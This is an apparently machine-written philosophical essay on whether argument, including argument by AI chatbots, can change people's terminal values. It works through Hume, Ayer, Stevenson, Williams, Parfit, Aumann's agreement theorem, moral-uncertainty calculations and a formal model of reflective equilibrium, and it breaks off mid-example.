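# Can AI Systems Productively Argue with Humans about Terminal Values?

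## What terminal values are and what arguing about them could achieve

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because it leads to something else they value. Most people want money for what it buys. Many want their children to be happy, and would find it odd to be asked what that happiness was for. Moral principles can similarly derive from other principles. Someone may think tax evasion is wrong because it is a kind of cheating, but not derive the rule against cheating from any other principle. That rule is then a basic moral principle for that person.

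People often resolve disputes about instrumental values, because evidence can show what leads to what. It is harder to say whether argument can resolve disputes about terminal values. The question now matters in practice because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will discuss abortion, eating meat or duties to ageing parents with anyone who brings them up. If reasoned argument can correct or reconcile basic commitments, these systems might help users think better about what matters to them. But if argument only rearranges commitments people already have, a system that changes a user's values may have done so through something other than the reasons it gave.

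### Where the term comes from

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach brought "terminal values" into psychology. In 1973 he defined a value as an enduring belief that some mode of conduct or end-state of existence is preferable to its opposite (quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). Respondents to his survey rank two lists separately. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, describe the lists as 18 terminal values, the end-states people aspire to, and 18 instrumental values, the modes of behaviour that serve as means to those ends. Most researchers have since moved to Shalom Schwartz's framework, but Rokeach's survey is still used.

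Rokeach used "terminal" for states of affairs and "instrumental" for ways of behaving, while philosophers call a value terminal if justification stops there. A printed version of the *Rokeach Values Survey* lists "a comfortable life" and "national security" as terminal values, and "honest" and "loving" as instrumental ones. Yet most people who want their country safe from attack want it for the sake of the lives and freedoms an attack would destroy, and plenty of people refuse to lie even when honesty gains them nothing.

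Philosophers often call terminal value "final value". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish it from intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties. A person may treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake, even though its value to that person depends on whose ring it was rather than on its internal properties.

In writing on AI, the usage owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets out the difference with a small model of a decision. An agent has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a set of beliefs about how probable each outcome is given each action. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

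EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Yudkowsky's example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. He assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. Suppose he then comes to believe that she is allergic, and that penicillin would cut her chance to 0.1. Giving her the drug now has a lower expected utility than withholding it, so he fights to keep it away from her. He still values her survival as much as before. Terminal values are part of the utility function, while instrumental values depend on the probabilities. In this model, evidence changes the probabilities but cannot by itself change the utility function.

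A terminal value need not override everything else. The same man would not save his sister if her recovery caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky handles this by evaluating each outcome as a whole, so "sister lives, Earth destroyed" is a single, very bad outcome, even though her life still counts for its own sake.

People's values are not organized this neatly. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief to someone who holds both, though the first depends heavily on what gun bans do. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, people cannot fully introspect their terminal values, which often contradict one another and change over time. The model is best used to ask what a given argument is aimed at, and is a poor guide to what people would find by introspection.

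### One dispute taken apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives an example in which Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies this. The entry does not specify their reasons, but some are easy to think of.

| Layer | Jane | Eric |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Farmed chickens suffer badly. People can eat well without meat. When shoppers buy less, farmers raise fewer birds. | Chickens feel very little. Giving up meat is bad for one's health. One shopper makes no difference. |
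| Basic principles | Suffering matters equally, whatever the species of the sufferer. | Human interests come before those of animals. |
| Derived moral claims | Buying chicken from a large farm is wrong. | Buying chicken from a large farm is permissible. |

Each derived claim depends on both of the other rows. To condemn a chicken farm, Jane needs both her principle about suffering and the factual claim that chickens suffer there. A disagreement about a derived claim can therefore start in either of the rows above it, or in both.

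Eric does not need to hold every view in his column. He might share Jane's principle and reject only her view of what chickens feel. He might accept her view of chickens but hold that animal suffering has no moral weight. Or he might agree with her about both chickens and suffering, but think that his own shopping changes nothing on any farm. In each case he says the same words at dinner and orders the same meal, but a study of animal pain is relevant only to the first.

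People often misjudge whether they disagree about terminal values or about facts. In Yudkowsky's example, both sides of the gun control debate want less crime but disagree about whether a ban would reduce it, and each side concludes that its opponents must be sociopaths. People can also mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. Yudkowsky doubts that an argument about female circumcision is a factual argument about how best to achieve a shared value of treating women fairly.

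### Why the layer is hard to find

The obvious method is to assume the disputed facts are true and see whether the verdict changes. Jane can ask Eric whether he would still eat chickens if they suffered just as dogs do. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, recommends such thought experiments because an instrumental value that reliably accompanies a terminal one is easy to mistake for it. Someone who values biodiversity can imagine a rare rodent species disappearing without affecting anyone or anything else. If the loss seems not to matter, they valued biodiversity for its effects.

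The method has a limit, which the economist Amartya Sen identified in 1967 and Putnam (2004) discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Sen called a value judgement basic to a person if no conceivable revision of factual assumptions would make that person revise it. His example was the judgement that a government should not let the money supply outgrow national output. Someone who holds it probably does so because of a theory about inflation. If someone else disputes the theory, the person may retreat to the judgement that governments should not cause inflation, which may itself rest on beliefs about what inflation does. The person can keep retreating in this way, but nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts, so nobody can be certain that the last judgement reached would survive them all. Sen concluded that some value judgements are "demonstrably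 non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic."

This asymmetry matters when someone wants to end a discussion with "we just have different values". The economist Lionel Robbins wrote that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", and gave the morality of charging interest as an example where there is no room for argument. Sen asked how Robbins could know that the disagreement was basic for both parties. If Eric changes his verdict under imagined facts even once, the verdict depended on facts, but if he holds firm in every case Jane tries, she may just not have found the fact that would move him.

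Motives make it even harder to tell whether a dispute is about facts. Eric likes chicken, and the entry on disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers have suggested that self-interest makes people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. If Jane answers his point about health and he immediately raises one about farm economics, he may be using factual claims to defend a conclusion that does not depend on them. Their dispute would then not really be about facts, though an observer who heard only the exchange could not be sure.

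Researchers who study whole communities meet the same difficulty. Richard Brandt reported in 1954 that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes in ways he could not trace to different factual beliefs, though critics have disputed the finding. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett later argued that white Southerners in the United States are more accepting of certain kinds of violence because of a "culture of honor". They traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation protected a man's cattle. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich suggested that this regional disagreement would probably survive full information and good reasoning. They conceded that the case was tentative, because nobody had checked what Northerners and Southerners would think after careful reflection.

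### What realists and anti-realists expect of long argument

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. It treats independence from human thought as an addition that some accounts make. If realism is correct, Jane and Eric cannot both be right about meat, any more than they could both be right about the age of the Earth. Realists therefore have some reason to expect long, careful argument to bring people to agreement, provided that humans can find out what the moral facts are. They can attribute continued disagreement to mistakes about other facts, to self-interest that distorts people's thinking, or, as Derek Parfit suggested in 1984, to the youth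 of secular moral reasoning. Some realists also allow that certain moral questions have no determinate answer.

Moral anti-realism denies that there are such independent truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into noncognitivism, error theory and non-objectivism. Noncognitivism holds that moral claims express attitudes rather than state facts, error theory that they are attempts to state facts that always fail, and non-objectivism that moral facts exist but not objectively. An anti-realist will generally expect argument to bring agreement only between people who already have enough in common. The error theorist John Mackie thought that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously rather than the reverse. If so, two people with very different lives could argue honestly for years and still disagree.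 But anti-realism also allows for widespread agreement, since humans share many needs and circumstances. Convergence, in which people with different starting views move toward the same view, would therefore fit realism well without proving it.

Much of what argument can achieve doesn't depend on whether realism or anti-realism is right. If Eric is wrong about what chickens feel, he is wrong on both accounts, and even philosophers such as Charles Stevenson, who thought moral judgements express attitudes, accepted that facts could change those attitudes. The two positions differ over what it would mean for Jane and Eric to finally agree about meat. A realist can hope they have discovered something, while many anti-realists would say only that their attitudes now match.

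### Four results that would make an argument productive

An argument is productive if it corrects a factual error, removes an inconsistency, shows exactly where two people's values differ, or brings them to agree for reasons they can inspect.

The simplest thing an argument can achieve is to correct a factual mistake. Eric believes that nobody stays healthy without meat, sees evidence that many people do, and drops the belief. If his verdict depended on that belief, it changes too, as the brother's view of penicillin did. Eric has benefited from the argument even though none of his terminal values has changed.

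Inconsistency is a conflict between a person's own commitments. Suppose Eric condemns dogfighting because he thinks no amount of human enjoyment justifies making an animal suffer, but he also thinks the taste of chicken justifies what happens on farms. Jane can point out that these positions conflict. Eric may then give up meat, soften his view of dogfighting, or defend a difference between the two cases. He has to do one of these to be consistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

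An argument can also succeed when neither person changes their mind. Jane and Eric may discuss the facts, agree on nearly all of them, and find that she gives an hour of a chicken's pain as much weight as an hour of a person's, while he does not. They now know what they disagree about and can stop accusing each other of ignorance or cruelty. By Sen's reasoning, this finding is provisional, because a fact neither has considered might still change one person's view.

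Agreement is the most ambitious result, and it counts only if it comes about in the right way. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, discuss societies that abandon traditional values as their economies develop, and ask whether the rejection rested on, or would find support in, "a reasoned and involved internal critique". People sometimes stop valuing a thing merely because they can no longer have it, which does not justify the change. The same question applies to persuasion, the changing of someone's attitude through communication. Jane may persuade Eric because her reasons are good, or because she has worn him down or flattered him. She manipulates him if she deceives him or bypasses his judgement. Reasons he can inspect are ones he could state afterwards, check, and still accept once he knew how the conversation had influenced him.

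### Why a changed rating is not enough

Psychologists usually measure value change with questionnaires. Bardi and Goodwin define it as a change in the importance of a value, evident in a changed rating or ranking, and they assume that people know what their values are. This definition works for many purposes, but a changed rating or ranking does not show that an argument was productive.

People's answers to value surveys can change even when no one has argued with them. Rokeach gave his survey to 250 people twice, and *The Relationship of Forgiveness and Values with Meaning in Life*, a study of Polish students, reports that the coefficients for individual terminal values ranged from .51 to .88, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two occasions. At .51, the first ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the second. Because the survey uses rankings, a respondent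 who moves equality up the list must move something else down, even if they value it as much as before. The survey also asks people to rank "freedom", a word that Smallenbroek and colleagues observe can mean many things on its own. Someone who reads it as freedom from taxes in March and freedom of speech in June may give two different answers without having changed any value.

If people who heard an argument shift more than a control group that did not, the argument probably caused the shift, but the cause could still be almost anything in the conversation. Respondents may report what they think sounds good. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) discusses this weakness of self-reports, along with the doubt whether people can judge what they value at all. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure used in the line of experiments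 that Rokeach began. It showed students their peers' rankings and pointed out conflicts between their values and their picture of themselves, and the students then ranked equality and freedom higher. Some may have repaired a real inconsistency and others may have followed the crowd, but both would produce the same change in the rankings.

An unchanged rating also doesn't mean that nothing happened. Jane and Eric may discover that they disagree about how much a chicken's pain matters and still give the same ratings as before. A researcher who wants to know what an argument achieved has to ask Eric why he changed his view or kept it, check whether the facts that swayed him are true, and then consider whether he would return to his earlier verdict without those facts.

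## How an argument can change a basic value, and where it stops

Jane and Eric may agree on every fact about chickens and still give a chicken's pain different weights. Several philosophers have held that argument can do nothing more at that point. David Hume made the classic case for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the total influences the merchant only because he already cares about paying it. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect gets no motive from learning that one produces the other. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant all desires and emotions, including calm ones such as benevolence and the love of life, which people mistake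 for reason because they cause so little disturbance.

On this account, a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not work. Hume gives the example of longing for a fruit because you think it tastes excellent, a longing that stops once someone convinces you that it doesn't. Even then, the fault is in the judgement about the fruit, not in the longing itself. Hume accepted that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason, because it involves neither mistake.

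Realists reply that some preferences are irrational even though they involve no factual error. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. The man knows that pain on a Tuesday will feel just as bad, yet he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. On Hume's view this man may be strange but is not mistaken, so realists conclude that Hume's list of faults is incomplete.

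### Ayer and Stevenson on moral disputes

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), went further than Hume and denied that moral judgements state anything. He held that to say stealing money is wrong is to express disapproval, as if one had written "stealing money" followed by special exclamation marks. G. E. Moore had already objected to the related theory that moral statements report the speaker's feelings. On that theory, if one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, both can be truly reporting their own attitudes, so they are not disputing. Moore thought it obvious that people do dispute about values, but Ayer replied that "one really never does dispute about questions of value".

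According to Ayer, people in a moral dispute argue about the agent's motives, the effects of the action or the special circumstances. They hope that an opponent who accepts their view of the facts will also come to share their attitude. Ayer thought this hope was usually justified, because most opponents grew up in the same society and had the same moral education. With someone brought up differently, people run out of arguments and resort to abuse. Ayer challenged anyone who doubted this to construct even an imaginary argument about value that did not reduce to a question of logic or fact.

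Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, answers Richard Hare, a later philosopher of the same broad school. A young guest of Hare's had read Camus and decided that nothing matters, and Hare reassured him by explaining that the word "matters" only expresses somebody's concern. Parfit objects that when realists say suffering matters, they are making a claim about suffering that can be true or false. The two men arguing about thrift would then contradict each other after all. Ayer's further objection is harder to meet. What seems certain to one person can seem false to another, and nobody has a test that decides between conflicting moral intuitions. Parfit doesn't offer one, so his reply leaves the two men without a procedure for settling their disagreement. He says that explanations of moral truths soon reach truths that nobody can explain further, such as the badness of suffering.

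Charles Stevenson gave a less drastic account in a 1941 essay included in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. Stevenson's main example is a union that thinks a company ought to pay its workers more. The two sides may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits, but their disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. The company gains nothing by pointing out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, because that will not change anyone's attitude now. If the company agrees to the raise, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two sides still disagree about them.

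Changed beliefs often change attitudes, so evidence can settle many such disputes. But Stevenson argued that nothing guarantees this. Two people could share every belief, make no error and still have opposed attitudes because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say how often this happens. He recommended assuming that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, since people who assume this keep looking for factual differences. When the assumption fails, only non-rational influence remains, such as moving oratory.

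A realist can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists and their opponents agree that clashing desires usually accompany moral disputes. Realists add that the union and the company also hold incompatible beliefs about what the workers are owed, so one side can still be wrong after both accept the same accounts. They also think that people who share all the facts may still have shortcomings to correct. David Brink counts too little systematic reflection as one, and other philosophers add bias and lack of imagination. The encyclopedia calls a disagreement "radical" if it would survive the removal of every such shortcoming. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, for example, while others think that emotions can help people see what matters. As a result, nobody can say with confidence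 how many disputes are radical.

### Williams on what a person has reason to do

Bernard Williams revised Hume's position in *Internal and external reasons*. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the contents with tonic, though he thinks he does. Williams counted as motives not only desires but also loyalties, long-term projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things good or bad. Deliberation can find means to an aim, but it can also show how to fit two aims together, which of two conflicting aims matters more to the person, or what would count as an entertaining evening for someone who wants one.

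Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family could still say that he has a reason to enlist, whatever he cares about. Williams called this an external reason and doubted that any exist. To be rationally persuaded, Owen would have to acquire a new motive by deliberating correctly, but by hypothesis he has no motive from which that deliberation could start. His family can call him selfish or inconsiderate, and such charges are sometimes fair, but Williams thought that calling him irrational was bluff.

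Parfit replies with a case Williams had used, in which a man treats his wife badly and no amount of informed deliberation would change him. Parfit says the wife's unhappiness still gives the man a reason to treat her better. Williams had asked what difference such a reason would make to people like this, and Parfit answers that people who make claims about reasons are aiming at truth, not influence. It can be true that the Nazis acted wrongly even if that truth had no effect on any Nazi. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that arguments from cases like the cruel husband fail to convince anyone who does not share the intuition. Parfit also grants that Williams was realistic to give up hope of a moral argument that was guaranteed to motivate. The two philosophers therefore largely agree that argument may not change the husband, though they disagree about whether he has a reason to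 treat his wife better.

### Five ways to argue with Owen's grandfather

Most people have more varied motives than the cruel husband, so an argument with them has more places to start. Suppose Owen argues back, and his grandfather says he values the family's military tradition for its own sake.

Owen might first try to show that the tradition is only a means, by asking his grandfather whether it would still matter if soldiering took no courage and protected nobody. If his grandfather says it would not, then he values courage and service, and Owen can offer to show both by working as a doctor in an epidemic. Hume's theory fully covers this case, as it does the fruit example. The grandfather was wrong about which of his values were terminal, and Owen applied the ones he really had.

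Drawing out an unwelcome implication is more ambitious. If a family's trade gives each descendant a reason to take it up, then the grandson of a slave trader had a reason to trade in slaves. The grandfather may recoil from this and give up his principle, which was a basic one. Or he may say that he meant only honourable trades, and then Owen can ask what makes soldiering honourable. Either way, Owen's argument depends on the grandfather's horror of the slave trade, because without it the implication would not be unwelcome.

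Owen can also set one basic value against another. His grandfather loves him and reveres the tradition, and has perhaps never had to choose between them. Owen makes him choose by saying he would rather leave the family than enlist. Williams counted this kind of weighing as part of deliberation, and noted that the two values need not be amounts of the same thing. If the grandfather always cared more about Owen, he has only applied a ranking he already had. If he had no ranking, the argument has led him to form one, which changes his values even though he gives up neither.

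Next, Owen might ask where the value came from. Perhaps the first Wingrave soldier enlisted to escape his debts, and later generations revered the army because their fathers did. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, makes a similar point about belief. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts from before seeing any evidence. Hanson argues that people have no basis for trusting their own priors over other people's unless they can say why the process that produced theirs was better at tracking the truth. The argument carries over to values only if values can be true. It should worry the grandfather if he is a realist, but if he agrees with Ayer, he can admit that he got the value from his father and say he is glad he did. Owen's hatred of war has a history too, so he has to show that his values have a better source. At most, this line of argument weakens a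 basic value without supplying a new one.

Finally, Owen can take his grandfather to a military hospital. Williams thought people sometimes want something because they haven't fully imagined it, and stop wanting it once they have a more concrete sense of what it would involve. A visit like this can change a basic value without the help of any other principle, and realists who blame disagreement on a lack of imagination can treat what the grandfather sees there as evidence. But Hume described the same mechanism as a way of managing people. The same good or evil stirs violent passions when it is near and only calm ones when it is distant, so anyone who wants to push a man to act will usually do better to work on his violent passions. He noted that politicians give news more effect by first exciting a person's curiosity and then delaying before they tell him.

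Owen may be informing his grandfather or manipulating him, and the visit could look the same in both cases. It matters whether the ward is typical of what soldiers go through, and whether the old man would keep his new view if he learned why Owen had chosen that ward. Williams saw "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

### Which claim to give up

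The slave trade argument works by showing that three claims cannot all be true:

1. A family's trade gives each descendant a reason to take it up.
2. Some families traded in slaves.
3. Nobody ever had any reason to trade in slaves.

The argument is valid, and the second claim is historical fact. But logic does not determine which of the other claims to reject, just as it did not with Eric's views on dogfighting and chicken. Owen wants his grandfather to reject the first. His grandfather could instead reject the third and say that the slave trader's grandson did have a reason, but that much stronger reasons outweighed it.

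Probability makes the point more exact. If a set of claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. Suppose the grandfather starts out 90% sure of the first claim, certain of the second and 95% sure of the third. His doubts add up to 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15, so he has to find at least another 0.85. He could put all of it on the first claim, which leaves him 5% sure that family trades give reasons. He could also put all of it on the third, which leaves him 10% sure that nobody had a reason to trade in slaves. Owen's argument fixes the total but does not say where the doubt should go. (Ayer would reject the whole calculation, since he thought that moral claims are neither true nor false.)

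In *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, Taylor and Bosworth (2020) argue that citizens who were perfectly rational, and perfectly impartial between their own values and other people's, could not persistently disagree about policy. But they concede that a reader might take the strangeness of that conclusion as proof that such impartiality is too much to ask.

A person choosing between the claims has to decide which deserves more trust. One systematic way to do this is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other. How people actually respond to a counterexample is an empirical question. Owen's argument may lead the grandfather to give up a principle that he had not derived from any other. Ayer could say that the argument was about logic all along, and he would be right about the method, but his slogan makes this change in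 the grandfather's principles hard to see.

### What agreement on the facts guarantees

If disputes about values often begin as disputes about facts, it helps to know when rational people should agree on the facts. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that two people must assign the same probability to an event under two assumptions. The first is that they start with the same prior, and each revises it by the rules of probability after receiving private information. The second is that their revised probabilities, or posteriors, are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

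The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge, divided according to what the first person might have learned. That person's posterior is q₁ in every part, so the probability of the event given the whole set is also q₁. Dividing the set according to what the second person might have learned gives q₂ in the same way. The shared prior assigns the event only one probability given that set, so q₁ = q₂.

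Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each makes one private toss. Suppose one sees heads and the other sees tails. The first then gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. Once they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may have to exchange figures several times before they agree, but they will eventually agree.

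Real people rarely behave like this. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, review later work that loosens many of Aumann's assumptions. For example, the two people need not be certain of each other's honesty, and they may have biases if they try to correct for them. The assumption of a common prior matters much more. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities. This may be evidence that their priors differ, though he thought they might also suspect each other of systematic bias.

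Cowen and Hanson say that Aumann's theorem can apply even to morality, if people think that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Two people who think so and share a common prior could not then knowingly disagree about whether a chicken's pain counts as much as a person's. The theorem doesn't apply to this question for anyone who sees it as a matter of preference. In Yudkowsky's formula for expected utility, Aumann's result requires two people's probabilities to match, but not their utilities. Taylor and Bosworth likewise say that people who are rational in Aumann's sense and agree on every fact can still differ in their preferences and values.

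### One act and two weights

Suppose that an act is certain to kill one person and has a 0.9 probability of saving five others, who will otherwise die. Ruth and Daniel accept these figures. Count each life saved as 1, let w be the weight of killing someone compared with letting someone die, and give doing nothing a score of 0. Then

score = 5 × 0.9 − w = 4.5 − w

Ruth thinks that killing is exactly as bad as letting die, so w is 1 and the act scores 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. She would do it. Daniel thinks that killing is ten times as bad, so for him w is 10 and the act scores 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. He would refuse. They already agree about everything the act will do, so neither has a further fact to tell the other. Even if the five were certain to survive, the act would score −5 for Daniel. Their verdicts differ because Ruth's weight is below 4.5 and Daniel's is above it.

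Daniel may instead be unsure which of the two weights is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral view is right rather than about what will happen. Suppose he divides his confidence, or credence, between the two weights. One natural rule is to average them in proportion to his credence in each. At 30% credence in the tenfold weight, the expected weight is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and the act scores +0.8.

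| Daniel's credence in the tenfold weight | Expected weight of killing | Score of the act |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| 30% | 3.7 | +0.8 |
| 0% | 1 | +3.5 |

Daniel's verdict changes when his credence in the tenfold weight falls below about 39%. An argument that lowers it from 50% to 30% therefore takes him from refusing to consenting, though he has learned nothing new about the act. Ruth could lower it by showing him that the weight has an implication he cannot accept, or by persuading him that he got it from a source he does not trust. On a realist view, he has then revised a belief about morality. An anti-realist might say that he was unsure which weight he would hold after careful reflection, and now has a better idea. If he had been completely certain of the tenfold weight, Ruth would first have had to make him doubt it.

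### Whether the two scales share a unit

The calculation assumes that one point on the equal-weight scale is worth the same as one point on the tenfold scale. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends this kind of averaging only for moral views that measure how much better one option is than another, and only when those measurements can be compared between views. The table makes them comparable by assuming that a life saved is worth 1 on both scales.

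Neither view alone determines which unit to use, so Daniel could just as well assume that killing someone counts as −1 on both. On the tenfold view, a life saved is then worth only 0.1, and the act scores 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. On the equal-weight view, it still scores 3.5. Someone certain of either view would decide as before, but at 50% credence in each, the act now scores about +1.5 instead of −1.0. Daniel would now refuse only if he were more than 86% confident in the tenfold weight.

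In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the right method depends on what the views have in common. Some views only rank options, others measure the distances between them, and only some of those measurements can be compared. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* describes variance voting, which rescales the views so that each one's scores have the same spread across the options. With only two options, this amounts to following whichever view has more than half of Daniel's credence, so his verdict would change at 50%. The view that killing the innocent is always wrong, however many lives it would save, is even harder to include, because no finite weight can express it.

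Even a shared unit can produce odd results. Suppose Daniel gives 1% credence to a view on which killing is a million times as bad as letting die. That view alone adds 10,000 to the expected weight, so he must refuse, although he is 99% sure it is wrong. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, lists this "swamping" among the main problems for such calculations. Makins would replace the figure the view assigns with how much Daniel would want to do the act, supposing the view were true. If he would not care a million times as much under that supposition, the extreme view loses most of its effect on the result. The calculation then depends on the strength of Daniel's desires, which an argument may or may not be able to change.

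## Reflective equilibrium and whether it leads people to the same place

Owen's slave trade argument left his grandfather to choose between two claims. Many philosophers would advise the grandfather to look for a reflective equilibrium between his principles and his judgements about particular cases. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, traces the idea to a passage on logic that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman asked what justifies a rule of deduction, and answered that rules and particular inferences are justified by being brought into agreement with each other. People amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but he thought the circle was virtuous.

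On this account, the outcome depends on what people are unwilling to give up. If the grandfather is more attached to his principle about family trades than to his view of the slave trade, he will keep the principle. Someone with the opposite attachments will drop it, and both will have followed Goodman's method.

### Narrow and wide versions

John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he started from considered judgements, which people make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation. He chose these over the full set of a person's moral opinions, which he thought contained "irregularities and distortions". A verdict reached in a rage, for example, would not count. The person then looks for principles that fit the considered judgements, explain them and extend them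 to new cases.

Rawls derived his principles of justice from a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, explains that Rawls adjusted three things to one another: the description of this choice, the principles people would choose, and considered judgements about justice. If the chosen principles permitted something plainly unjust, Rawls could redescribe the choice or reconsider the judgement.

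Philosophers distinguish a narrow version of the method from a wide one, though they draw the line in slightly different places. In the narrow version, a person only brings principles and judgements into agreement. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in 1979, added background theories, such as a theory of what a person is. He wanted these theories to have a broader scope than the judgements at issue, so that they could show whether a principle was more than an accidental generalization from those judgements.

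Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett describe a roulette player who believes that 23 is likely to come up because it has not come up for a long time. He also accepts the general principle that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur. His principle and his judgement fit together, so he may be in narrow equilibrium. If he also has to fit them to probability theory, he must give both up. In ethics, however, people also disagree about the background theories. Daniels suggested that those disagreements might be easier to work on than disagreements about moral principles, but he did not claim that people would always resolve them.

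### A score for how well a view fits together

None of these descriptions specifies how to choose when a principle conflicts with a judgement. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) defines the choice exactly enough for a computer to make it. The paper's model has a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences the person accepts. They may conflict in ways the person has not noticed, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

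The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = αA·A(C,T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C|C0)

C0 stands for the commitments the person started with. The three α's are weights that add up to 1.

A stands for account, which measures how well the theory fits the person's current commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1. Each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view adds 0.3. If the penalties add up to p and the list has N sentences, not counting negations, then

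A = 1 − (p/N)²

S stands for systematicity, which rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles:

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

F stands for faithfulness to the starting point. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed adds a penalty of 1, while new commitments cost nothing. If these penalties add up to q, then

F = 1 − (q/N)²

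Because of the squares, a first departure costs little and each further one costs more.

The program starts from the initial commitments and finds the theory with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest score, and it repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The score cannot fall from one step to the next and there are only finitely many positions, so the process always stops, but it can stop before reaching the best position. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full" equilibrium for a position with the highest possible score whose commitments exactly match the content of the theory.

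### The bystander at the switch

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
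4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Suppose Clara starts with the first three sentences. Sentence 4 would explain why the judge and the bystander on the bridge must not act, but it also implies that the bystander at the switch must not act either, which contradicts sentence 2.

Clara could give up her judgement about the switch and adopt sentence 4 as her only principle. Her commitments then match the content of her theory, so A is 1. She has one principle, so S is 1. She has reversed one initial commitment out of a list of four sentences, so F is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness,

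Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.99375

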